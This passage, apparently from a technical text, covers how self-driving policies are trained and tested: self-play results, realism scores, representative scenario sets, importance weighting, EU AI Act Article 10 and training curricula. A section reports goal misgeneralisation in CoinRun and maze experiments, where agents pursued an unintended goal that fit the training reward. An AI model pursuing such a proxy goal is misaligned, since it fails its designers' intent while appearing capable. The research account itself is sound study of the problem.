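One other feature of the benchmark lowers the human score, and another raises the planners' scores. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that the controller sometimes lets the car drift off the recorded path, which helps explain why human driving scores below 100 even in recorded traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges that nuPlan's measures reward conservative driving, so a planner that simply avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that drives like a person.

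### What Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres measure

With self-play, the other drivers react to the car and improve as it does. In Gigaflow, one network controls up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to trucks, in each simulated world.

Identical copies would make traffic predictable, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each road user its own reward weights, as the Tartu team later did. The basic penalty for a collision, for instance, varied from 0 to 3, and the penalty for crossing a stop line on red from 0 to 1. Some drivers became cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a rare few drove against the traffic. Each driver could observe its own weights but not anyone else's, so it had to be ready for different kinds of behaviour. The researchers also left up to 5% of road users temporarily unable to see other vehicles and caused up to 10% to brake suddenly for no reason.

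After 1.6 billion kilometres of training, the cars drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. An incident was any collision or departure from the road. But the test was easier than the training in several ways.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | Random for each road user | All set for safe, cautious driving |
| Random disturbances to movement | Yes | No |
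| Traffic lights | Random timings, sometimes switched off | CARLA's standard system |
| Time between decisions | 0.3 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Smallest possible road user | 0.8 × 0.8 metres | 2 × 1.5 metres |

The policy also perceived vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on each side than they were, which encouraged it to leave more room. Because of the minimum size, no road user in the test was as small as a pedestrian.

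For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. The simulated figure is stricter because it counts even the slightest contact as an incident. In every other respect the comparison favours the simulated cars, which have exact information and share the road only with cautious copies of themselves.

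The 3 million kilometres show that one policy can coordinate dozens of cars for a very long time with almost no collisions. This is difficult to achieve, and few simulators could measure such a low collision rate without bugs dominating the result. However, the figure does not measure how often the policy would crash if the other road users were people.

The same policy's results are very different in Waymax, where it drives among other kinds of drivers instead of copies of itself. In 44,097 scenes of 8 seconds each, it had 187 collisions, or about one per half hour of simulated driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who developed the policy, reviewed all of them. They attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the IDM cars, such as swerving into the trained car, and 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision already under way. That left five that the policy could have avoided, or about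 one in 20 hours. These figures depend on the developers' own judgement of fault, and the short scenes are not a sample of ordinary driving. The researchers say that nobody should make claims about real roads before transferring the policy to a physical car.

### When copies cover for each other

Self-play has worked best in games such as chess and Go. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes come from zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and that driving is probably different. When a chess program plays a copy of itself, the copy exposes the program's mistakes by exploiting them to win. In driving, the copy also does better by avoiding a crash, so it may brake and hide the other driver's mistake.

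Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policy relied too much on this kind of help. In CARLA, the trained car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. The trained car and the oncoming vehicle braked in time, but then neither moved, and the trained car stayed blocked. Three of its 15 collisions with other vehicles happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane.

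Their training records also show how much one driver's safety depends on the other. They drew each car's collision penalty at random from 0 to 1. Pairs in which at least one car had a penalty below 0.1 should make up 19% of all pairs, but they accounted for 49% of collisions. The other car's penalty made little difference in these pairs, so even a driver with a strong reason to avoid crashes had limited ability to prevent them.

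Varied weights therefore make self-play traffic less uniform, but the cars can still settle on conventions that people do not follow. Cornelisse and colleagues used human data to correct this problem. Designers can detect it only by comparing simulated traffic with human traffic.

### How closely simulated traffic resembles the real thing

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a standard test for this comparison. The simulator receives the first 1.1 seconds of a 9.1-second recording and continues the scene 32 times, with up to 128 road users. For features such as speed, distance to other objects and distance to the edge of the road, the scoring program estimates how likely the recorded value was, given those 32 versions.

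Suppose a driver passed a junction at 5.5 m/s. If 24 of the 32 simulated versions passed it at 5 to 6 m/s, the simulation gave that range a probability of about 0.75, and it scores well. If only two did, the probability was about 0.06. A simulation that produces a variety of plausible speeds therefore scores better than one that always produces the same wrong speed.

In the 2024 version of the test, movement counts for 20% of the score, interaction with others for 45% and position on the map for 35%. TerraZero's simulated vehicles scored 0.412, 0.797 and 0.853 on these parts, so their total was

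0.20 × 0.412 + 0.45 × 0.797 + 0.35 × 0.853 = 0.740

SPACER, the method that anchors self-play to human driving, scored 0.741 by the same calculation. But 3.6% of its vehicles collided, compared with 0.6% of TerraZero's, so drivers with similar overall realism scores can have very different collision rates.

Scores from the 2023 version need similar care:

| Simulated behaviour | Realism score |
|---|---|
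| The recording itself | 0.722 |
| TerraZero | 0.632 |
| Gigaflow | 0.619 |
| Everyone stands still | 0.501 |
| Everyone continues in a straight line | 0.324 |

A simulation in which nothing moves scores more than two thirds as high as the recording itself, partly because stationary vehicles rarely hit anything new. The score also rewards reproducing the apparent collisions in the recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that 30% of recorded pedestrians overlap with another object at some point. Most of them were presumably walking close to someone else or had poorly measured positions.

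Even a model that matches the recordings perfectly may still respond wrongly to a new action. Suppose two models learn from recordings of drivers following another car towards a red light. One learns to brake when the light is red, and the other learns to brake when the gap shrinks. In the recordings these usually happen together, so both models brake at the right moment and get similar scores. But if the trained car ahead stops at a green light because a child has run into the road, the second model brakes and the first drives into the back of the car.

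A policy in training constantly takes unusual actions, so it depends on responses that recordings rarely contain. Wu and colleagues say that most traffic models learned from recordings either do not react to the trained car or react less reliably as the simulation goes on. They also note that a policy can copy human movement closely and still drive badly, or score well on nuPlan by being too cautious, so they report both similarity to human movement and nuPlan scores. Neither measure includes a real driver's response to an unusual action. To learn that response, researchers would have to observe people facing the same action or find enough recordings of someone else taking it.

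## What makes a set of situations representative

The scenario distribution D defines success as much as the reward and the simulator do. Two teams that use the same reward and simulator can rank the same two policies in opposite orders if they test them on different scenarios.

### Two policies and one rare situation

Suppose a developer has to choose between two driving policies. Policy A fails in one routine scene out of 100,000 and in one scene out of 10 when a pedestrian jaywalks, or steps into the road away from a crossing. Policy B fails in one routine scene out of 20,000 and in one jaywalking scene out of 100. So A is five times as reliable in routine scenes, and B is ten times as reliable with jaywalkers.

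If q is the share of scenes with a jaywalker, the overall failure rates are

A: (1 − q) × 0.00001 + q × 0.1

B: (1 − q) × 0.00005 + q × 0.01

| Share of scenes with a jaywalker | A's failures per 100,000 scenes | B's failures per 100,000 scenes | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.0 | 6.0 | B |
| 0.044% | 5.4 | 5.4 | About equal |
| 0.01% | 2.0 | 5.1 | A |

Setting the two formulas equal gives q = 0.00004/0.09004, which is about 0.044%, or one scene in 2,250. B is safer than A only when q is higher than that.

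Estimating q from recorded driving takes a lot of recordings. If 10,000 recorded scenes include four jaywalkers, the best estimate of q is 0.04%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.10%, so the developer still doesn't know which policy is safer. More recordings would narrow the interval, but the developer would still have to choose which roads to record. People jaywalk more often outside a nightclub than on a ring road, so the right value of q depends on where and when the cars will drive.

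### Four meanings of "representative"

Developers who call a set of scenes representative may mean any of four things. The last column of the table applies each meaning to the two policies when jaywalkers appear in 0.01% of real scenes.

| Meaning | Useful for | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes appear as often as on the road | Predicting how often the car will fail | A |
| Every type of scene appears | Finding gaps in what the policy can do | B |
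| Scenes count in proportion to the harm at stake | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | B |
| Scenes are the ones the policy finds hard | Training, and searching for faults | Depends on whose failures the developer collects |

A test set directly predicts the failure rate on the road only if each kind of situation appears in it as often as it does on the road. But such a set consists almost entirely of easy scenes. If jaywalkers appear in 0.01% of scenes, a test of 10,000 scenes would include one scene with a jaywalker on average, and policy A would probably pass the test.

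A set that covers every type often gives each type the same weight. With two types weighted equally, A fails in 5% of test scenes and B in 0.5%. These figures are poor estimates of failure rates on the road, where far fewer than half of all scenes involve a jaywalker. They also depend on how the developer divides the scenes into types. Splitting jaywalkers into adults, children and groups would make jaywalking three quarters of the test instead of half.

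Weighting scenes by harm accounts for some failures being worse than others. Suppose a failure in a routine scene scrapes a bumper and counts as 1 unit of harm, while a failure with a jaywalker counts as 100. Per 100,000 scenes, A causes 101 units of harm and B causes 15, although A fails less often. Someone has to choose the factor of 100, just as they would the crash penalty in a reward. If the reward already includes that factor, weighting the scenes as well counts the harm twice.

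Hard scenes are useful in training because a policy learns little from situations it already handles, but they are a poor basis for comparing policies. If a developer collects the scenes in which policy A failed and uses them to compare A with policy B, B will look better even if it fails more often everywhere else.

### Testing many rare scenes and correcting the result

A developer can test far more jaywalkers than the road would supply and still estimate the failure rate on the road. The method is importance weighting. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x on the road, g(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the chance that the policy fails in it. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) changes nothing, so

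road failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ g(x) × [p(x)/g(x)] × f(x)

The expression on the right is an average over scenes drawn from the test distribution, with each failure weighted by p(x)/g(x). A scene that is 500 times as common in the test as on the road gets a weight of 1/500.

The table shows a test of policy B on 100,000 scenes, half of which include jaywalkers. On the road, jaywalkers appear in 0.1% of scenes.

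| Scene | Share on the road | Share in the test | Weight | Expected failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Jaywalking | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 1.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 6.0 per 100,000 scenes, the same as in the first table.

Oversampling does not always make the estimate more precise. For policy A, whose failures mostly involve jaywalkers, the standard error falls from 30% of the estimate to 13%. For policy B, it rises from 41% to 53%. Most of B's failures on the road happen in routine scenes, and this test includes only half as many routine scenes as a test with the same mix of scenes as the road. The best choice of scenes therefore depends on where the policy fails, and the developer is running the test to learn that.

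Oversampling also matters in training, because it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a car loses 1 point for slowing down at a parked van and 1,000 for hitting a child, and on the road a child runs out from behind one van in 10,000. Driving past at full speed then loses 0.1 points on average, so the best policy does not slow down. If the developer makes such children 100 times as common in training, driving past at full speed loses 10 points on average, and the best policy slows down at every van. Weighting the returns to correct for the oversampling would restore the original behaviour. But if the developer prefers the cautious car, the penalty for hitting a child was too low, which the oversampling hid.

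This problem arises because the policy's observations don't show which vans hide a child. If a jaywalker is visible, the policy can respond without changing how it drives in other scenes.

Weighting cannot correct for a type of scene that the test leaves out. If g(x) is zero, the program never draws the scene, so the test cannot count failures in it. Suppose 0.01% of real scenes involve a flooded road, and policy B fails in half of them. These failures raise the true rate from 6 to 11 per 100,000 scenes. A test without floods would still give 6, and running it for longer would only shrink the margin of error around that wrong number.

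### How many miles of driving would be enough

An alternative is to count crashes on real roads, which include floods and everything else that a test designer might forget. But serious crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a car would have to drive without a fatal crash to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

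American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a death rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the car's rate is below the human one, we need a distance that a car with the human rate would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

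A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

The formula is based on the assumption that all miles are equally dangerous, so the miles also have to be representative. A car could drive 275 million miles on dry, empty motorways without providing any evidence of how safely it drives on city streets. Software updates are another problem, because the earlier miles were driven under the old policy.

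*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the rarity of crashes is a fundamental obstacle to training as well as testing. Most recorded driving contains almost no information about crashes, so the amount of data needed often grows sharply as crashes become rarer.

Accelerated testing gets round this by using importance weighting. Feng, Sun and colleagues described one version in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test, and left uneventful moments out of that training so they wouldn't obscure the useful information. If human drivers would cut in dangerously at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the simulated driver does so half the time, a crash that follows gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The team tested a real car on a track with simulated traffic around it, and found the method 1,000 to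 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing.

The weights are accurate only if the model of normal driving is accurate. If human drivers actually cut in once in 1,000 times, the correct weight is ten times as large. Developers also have to guess which manoeuvres will be dangerous for a particular car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) presents a method that starts with surrogate models, simplified stand-ins for the car, and learns where the real car's safety differs from theirs. This would help with a car like policy B, which fails where a tester would not expect it to.

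### Fleet records and lists of test scenarios

In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates of the company's robotaxis with human benchmarks over 56.7 million driverless miles and found far fewer crashes with injuries. That distance is long enough to compare injury rates, but not death rates. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths on average over that distance, and there would be none 54% of the time. The cars drove in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so the data contain little evidence about driving in snow.

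Regulators cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving before approving a car, so they also use scenarios. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, list traffic situations for testing, such as changing lanes, turning at junctions and joining a motorway. The list helps ensure that these situations are tested, which is coverage as defined in the table above, but it does not measure how often the car fails. Policy A would pass ten jaywalking tests in a row 35% of the time, and it would take 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

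Manufacturers can also prepare specifically for a published list of test situations. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 rely on a safety case, so the manufacturer has to argue that the evidence it chose was adequate.

### When every training level fits two goals

Badly chosen situations can distort a test result, and they can also leave undetermined which goal the policy learns, even if the reward is correct. The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts on the far left, has to avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin on the far right.

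In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

The reward was correct on every training level. But consider two possible goals:

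- R pays 10 points for touching the coin.
- R′ pays 10 points for reaching the right-hand end.

In training, an agent achieved both goals or neither. Every policy therefore had the same average return under R and R′, and no amount of further training on such levels could have distinguished the reward the designers meant from the other. The algorithm could learn whichever goal was easier, and "go right" seems to have been easier than "find the coin". Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity.

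Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or runs into obstacles has instead lost the capability. To tell these failures apart, the researchers ask whether the agent's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of an arbitrary policy. They accept that several goals can fit the same behaviour. For instance, the agent might have been heading for the wall, though further tests favoured "go right".

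In a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character running right often touches the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Those 100,000 levels differed in layout and difficulty, but not in where the coin was placed. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level. But a little variety was not always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position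 within one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

Another of their experiments changed only how often familiar objects appeared. An agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing. Both keys and chests had appeared in training, so checking that training included every type of object would not have revealed the problem.

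A driving policy could go wrong in the same way. If simulated pedestrians cross only at marked crossings, "stop for pedestrians" and "stop at occupied crossings" earn the same reward in every scene. The policy may learn either, and only a jaywalker would reveal the difference. To prevent this, designers have to think of the unintended goals that fit their scenes and add situations where those goals earn a different reward from the intended one. Including situations as often as they occur on real roads doesn't guarantee enough of these, because they may be rare there too.

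### What Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is one of the few laws that require developers to use representative data. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

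The article does not specify which of the four meanings of "representative" applies. "Appropriate statistical properties" suggests matching real frequencies, while "complete" suggests covering every type of situation. The duty to look for biases that could affect health and safety makes harm relevant too. One reading could favour policy A and another policy B, so a developer would have to justify the choice of reading based on the intended purpose.

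In *How Data-Related AI Research can Support Technical Solutions for Regulatory Compliance*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber link the article's criteria to methods from machine learning research and separate intrinsic data quality from quality that depends on context. How accurately a simulator moves a jaywalker would be a matter of intrinsic quality, while how often jaywalkers should appear would depend on context.

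Supervised learning fits these requirements well because an inspector can examine a fixed set of examples. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes Recital 67 of the Act's explanatory preamble, which applies the requirements to labels as well. In reinforcement learning there may be no labels, and the policy produces most of its own training data.

Article 10 requires developers to meet its criteria "whenever such data sets are used". The phrase was already in the 2024 Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept it and changed the cross-references around it. The phrase leaves at least two readings open for a policy trained in a simulator:

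- **Narrow reading.** A simulator is a program, not a data set, so the requirements for training data do not apply to the episodes it generates. They still apply to any recordings the developer uses and to a fixed set of test scenes.
- **Broad reading.** The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Simulated episodes serve that purpose, so they count too.

A separate rule applies the criteria only to testing data if a system involves no model training. The rule does not cover systems developed with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning trains a model.

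The narrow reading, which counts only data sets, could leave out the most important choices. Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, combined recorded driving with billions of simulated steps. The recordings are data sets, but the simulated steps also depended on the reward and on how the simulator moved the cars, neither of which is a data set.

The broad reading includes the simulated steps, but the criteria fit them poorly. A log of simulated episodes contains no errors in the ordinary sense, because it records exactly what the simulator computed. If every simulated van brakes too well, the error is in the program. Early episodes also don't need to resemble real traffic, and they can't, because they are full of crashes.

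Legal scholars and computer scientists have noticed parts of this problem. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) wrote that the draft Act's "training, validation and testing data" are terms from supervised learning, and that reinforcement learning uses different techniques. They called for the Act to cover more types of data. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that Article 10 presumes a finite data set that developers can process before deployment, whereas an AI agent may take in new data while it works. Their concern is the privacy of personal data, but a policy that generates its own training data conflicts with the same assumption.

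Before the Act became law, the law professor Philipp Hacker argued in *A Legal Framework for AI Training Data* (2021) that EU law dealt inadequately with training data. He proposed a quality regime for data sets that would also address discrimination. His *AI in EU Law* (2026) describes training as collecting data, preparing it and then optimising the model's parameters. That order suits supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning data collection and optimisation alternate, so a regulator who wanted to check the data before training would find that most of it did not exist yet.

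A regulator could instead inspect the process that generates the data. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats simulator data as a separate category that requires an audit of the simulation's parameters and the reward. For a driving policy, the audit would also need to cover the distribution of scenarios. Other parts of the Act may already cover some of these choices, since they require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously and make their systems robust, whether or not they use a data set.

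Article 10 is easier to apply to language models trained on mathematics or code, because their developers usually have a fixed set of problems with an answer key or tests. An inspector could check whether the problems are varied enough and whether the answers are correct.

### How far vehicles fall outside the article

Article 10 does not apply directly to cars. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists vehicles among the products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For high-risk systems in these products, the amended Article 2(2) applies only a few provisions, and Article 10 is not among them.

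It can still have an indirect effect. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, "into account" when it adopts certain technical rules on AI safety components in automated vehicles. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that this duty does not cover the separate obligations for companies that provide or use high-risk systems.

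The 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for comfort or convenience. Any system whose failure would endanger people counts, which clearly includes a policy that steers and brakes a car.

Article 109 has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission when writing rules, not manufacturers. The existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022, before the AI Act. When the Commission revises them, it could turn "sufficiently representative" into specific requirements, such as which types of scenario a manufacturer must test and how it should estimate their frequency on the road. But "taken into account" is a weak instruction, so the Commission could also decide that the existing list of traffic situations is enough.

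## Generating and selecting training scenarios

Programs generate most training scenarios for driving, because recordings of real traffic contain few jaywalkers and nobody can write millions of scenes by hand. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | Input | How it produces scenes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log sampling | Recorded drives | Draws recorded scenes at random | Most scenes are routine |
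| Procedural generation | Maps and a list of hazards | Places road users, goals and hazards by random rules | Hazards that are not on the list never appear |
| Prioritised replay | A large set of scenes | Repeats the scenes that seem most instructive | A scene can score highly for the wrong reason |
| Regret-based design | A scene with adjustable settings | Looks for settings that a better driver could handle and the policy can't | Poor estimates of what a better driver could do |
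| Adversarial generation | A scene and a trained policy | Changes what other road users do until the policy fails | Crashes that nobody could avoid or no real driver would cause |

### Drawing scenes from recordings

In log sampling, each recording supplies a starting situation. Cornelisse and colleagues used nine-second recordings from Waymo's data. The program copies the road layout and the starting positions of up to 32 road users, and sets each one's destination to where it ended up in the recording. The policy takes over from the first moment.

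These starting situations are realistic because they happened, but most of them are dull. Wu and colleagues write that recorded driving is mostly lane following, gentle curves and routine stops. In many of the Waymo scenes, the recorded car reached its destination without having to coordinate with anyone.

To find harder scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues counted how often the car's path crossed other road users' paths in 10,000 recordings, and kept the 200 with the most crossings. This filter takes little compute but is rough, since two paths can cross without both road users being there at the same time. It can also only find scenes that are in the recordings.

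### Building scenes from a map

TerraZero, Wu and colleagues' simulator, can start cars from recorded positions, but the policies they report were trained without them. Those policies used recorded data only for the maps. The program builds a new scene in six steps:

1. It loads a map and picks the number of vehicles at random. This number can exceed the number in the recording.
2. It places each vehicle on a lane, facing the right way and moving slowly, and tries again if the vehicle overlaps another or is off the road.
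3. It gives each vehicle a goal by following the lanes forward and choosing at random where they fork. For 30% of the vehicles it then hides the goal, so that the policy also learns to drive sensibly without one.
4. It adds road users and obstacles that follow fixed rules. These include parked cars, construction zones with cones and workers, debris, crashed cars, and pedestrians who use crossings or jaywalk.
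5. It runs each traffic light on its own random timer. The lights at a junction are therefore uncoordinated, and conflicting streams of traffic can get a green light together.
6. It varies the vehicles' sizes, handling and reward weights.

Hazards of the same type also vary. Crashed cars, for example, can form a random cluster, a rear-end chain, a T-shape or an outward fan.

Random placement rarely produces a scene that begins with a car joining a motorway at full speed, because vehicles start slowly. Log sampling avoids this weakness. Wu and colleagues offer a mixed mode that takes some starting positions from recordings, but did not use it for their reported policies.

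TerraZero scored 94.19 on val14, the standard nuPlan test, slightly ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. A second test, InterPlan, modifies nuPlan scenes to include rare situations: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, stopped vehicles, overtaking with oncoming traffic, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The same TerraZero policy scored 70.87 on the 80 official InterPlan scenes, where the best earlier score was 63.66, from a rule-based planner. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan comparison, scored 42. On a larger set of 335 scenes, TerraZero scored 71.31. It rarely caused a crash there (95.5 out of 100), but it scored only 67.1 for progress along the route, so it often got held up.

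Wu and colleagues credit the generated hazards for the InterPlan result. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second policy without the hazards. The other planners in the comparison also differ from TerraZero in their networks, rewards and amount of training. For each test, Wu and colleagues also set the reward weights and handling values that the policy observes, which changes how it drives without retraining it.

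Their closest experiment varied the maps instead. They trained five policies for a shorter time, each on different maps, and tested them on maps from Waymo and four nuPlan cities. A policy trained on five synthetic CARLA towns averaged 0.720 for realism and 0.722 for safety. The best averages, from policies trained on far larger collections of real maps, were 0.731 and 0.740. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The first policy had apparently learned to follow the lanes' direction rather than to keep right. Each score comes from only about 100 scenes, but the results suggest that random variation can make up for a small number of maps.

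Wu and colleagues chose the list of hazards themselves. They criticise Gigaflow for leaving out construction zones, crashed cars, parked cars and jaywalkers, which they describe as the cases that tests like InterPlan cover. They acknowledge that InterPlan's scenes resemble ones the policy has practised. InterPlan therefore tests how well the policy handles new versions of the hazards on the list. The list doesn't include floods, so a good InterPlan score would not show how the policy drives through one.

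### How many training maps are enough

Cornelisse and colleagues measured the effect of the number of maps by training policies through self-play on 10 to 50,000 Waymo scenes with the same reward. The table shows the results for policies trained without human driving data, tested on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. In these tests, the other road users followed either their recorded trajectories or the IDM.

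| Training maps | At fault, recorded traffic | All collisions, recorded traffic | At fault, IDM traffic | All collisions, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 50.1% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 34.3% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 10.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Most of the improvement comes within the first 1,000 maps. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 still nearly halves the at-fault rate, but the next 40,000 maps don't reduce it further. Its small rise from 4.1% to 4.9% could easily be chance. Total collisions keep falling slightly, though that difference is also close to the margin of error.

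In this experiment, adding maps reduced the at-fault rate in recorded traffic more than adding human driving data did. With ten maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate from 46.2% to 34.6%. Using 1,000 maps and no human driving data reduced it to 7.6%.

The number of different situations probably matters more than the number of maps, which would reconcile Cornelisse and colleagues' finding with TerraZero's good results from five towns. A "map" in their experiment is a small area with one set of starting positions and destinations, so ten maps provide only ten starting situations. TerraZero generates new positions, goals and hazards every time it uses a town.

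The levelling off may also occur because extra scenes drawn in the same way contain the same small share of difficult ones. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that their policies still struggle with difficult traffic interactions because these are rare in the training scenes. They propose practising difficult scenes more often, which is the purpose of an automatic curriculum.

### Replaying the most instructive scenes

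A curriculum changes the scenario distribution as the policy learns. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a widely used version, in which a program scores each scene, which researchers call a level, after the policy has practised it and repeats the high-scoring ones.

Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, applied the method to Waymo scenes in the simulator GPUDrive. Their program repeats these steps:

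1. It decides at random whether to draw a new scene or replay an earlier one.
2. The policy drives all the cars in the scene.
3. The program scores the scene and updates its ranking.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy.

When the program replays an earlier scene, the probability of choosing a particular one is

(1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale

P_score is higher for scenes with a high rank, and P_stale is higher for scenes that the program has not used for a long time. P_stale is needed because a scene's score reflects the policy at the time the scene was last used. If ρ is 0.1, a scene with a probability of 5% under P_score and 20% under P_stale has an overall probability of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%.

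One simple score for a scene is its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of cars that reach their goals. It is zero when all the cars succeed or all fail, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half succeed. The policy therefore trains most on scenes it sometimes solves.

With 1,000 training scenes, replay reached a 99% success rate on new scenes a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling and took 77% less time. With 80,000 scenes, it needed 72% fewer steps. Simply favouring crowded scenes worked as well as replay at that scale but worse with 1,000 scenes. No single way of scoring scenes was best at every scale.

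Success here means reaching the goal. The simulator does not end an episode after a collision, so a car that crashes and then arrives still counts as successful. Koprulu and colleagues tracked collisions separately and also tried a stricter score that counts only safe arrivals.

Learnability can also rank scenes highly for reasons unrelated to what the policy can learn from them. If one of two cars fails, p is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. If one of twenty fails, p is 0.95 and the score is about 0.05. Late in training, when failures were rare, the program therefore selected scenes with few cars more and more often. Scenes in which success depends on luck can also score highly. If another car swerves into the trained car half the time and nothing can prevent the crash, the score stays at 0.25 however long training continues.

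A curriculum also cannot correct the reward. Koprulu and colleagues prioritised scenes in which the policy drove least like the recorded humans. This sped up learning, because those scenes tended to be difficult early in training, but it did not make the driving more humanlike. The reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road, so the policy got better at those things whichever scenes it practised.

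### Why the hardest scenes can be useless

A program that builds new scenes needs a criterion for which ones are worth building. If the criterion is only how badly the policy fails, the program can meet it by creating scenes that nobody could handle.

Regret avoids this problem. For a policy π in a scene θ,

regret = (return of the best possible policy in θ) − (return of π in θ)

The earlier cut-in example, with the automated car at 90 km/h and the other car at 54 km/h, provides three scenes. In these scenes, the automated car can brake but not swerve. A driver who began braking immediately, at the rate in UN Regulation 157, would need a gap of 9.5 metres to avoid a crash. The reward is 1 for avoiding a crash and 0 for crashing.

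| Gap | Policy avoids the crash | Best driver avoids the crash | Policy's failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 metres | 40% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 5 metres | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A program that maximises failure picks the 5-metre gap, where the policy learns nothing because every action earns 0. One that maximises regret picks the 15-metre gap, where better driving would earn more reward.

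*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with mazes. Placing blocks at random rarely produces anything like a maze. If a program places the blocks and is rewarded when the agent fails, it walls off the goal.

The best possible policy is usually unknown, so the PAIRED method trains a second agent, the antagonist, to stand in for it. The antagonist attempts the same scenes as the protagonist, which is the agent the designers want to train. A third learner, the generator, builds the scenes. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

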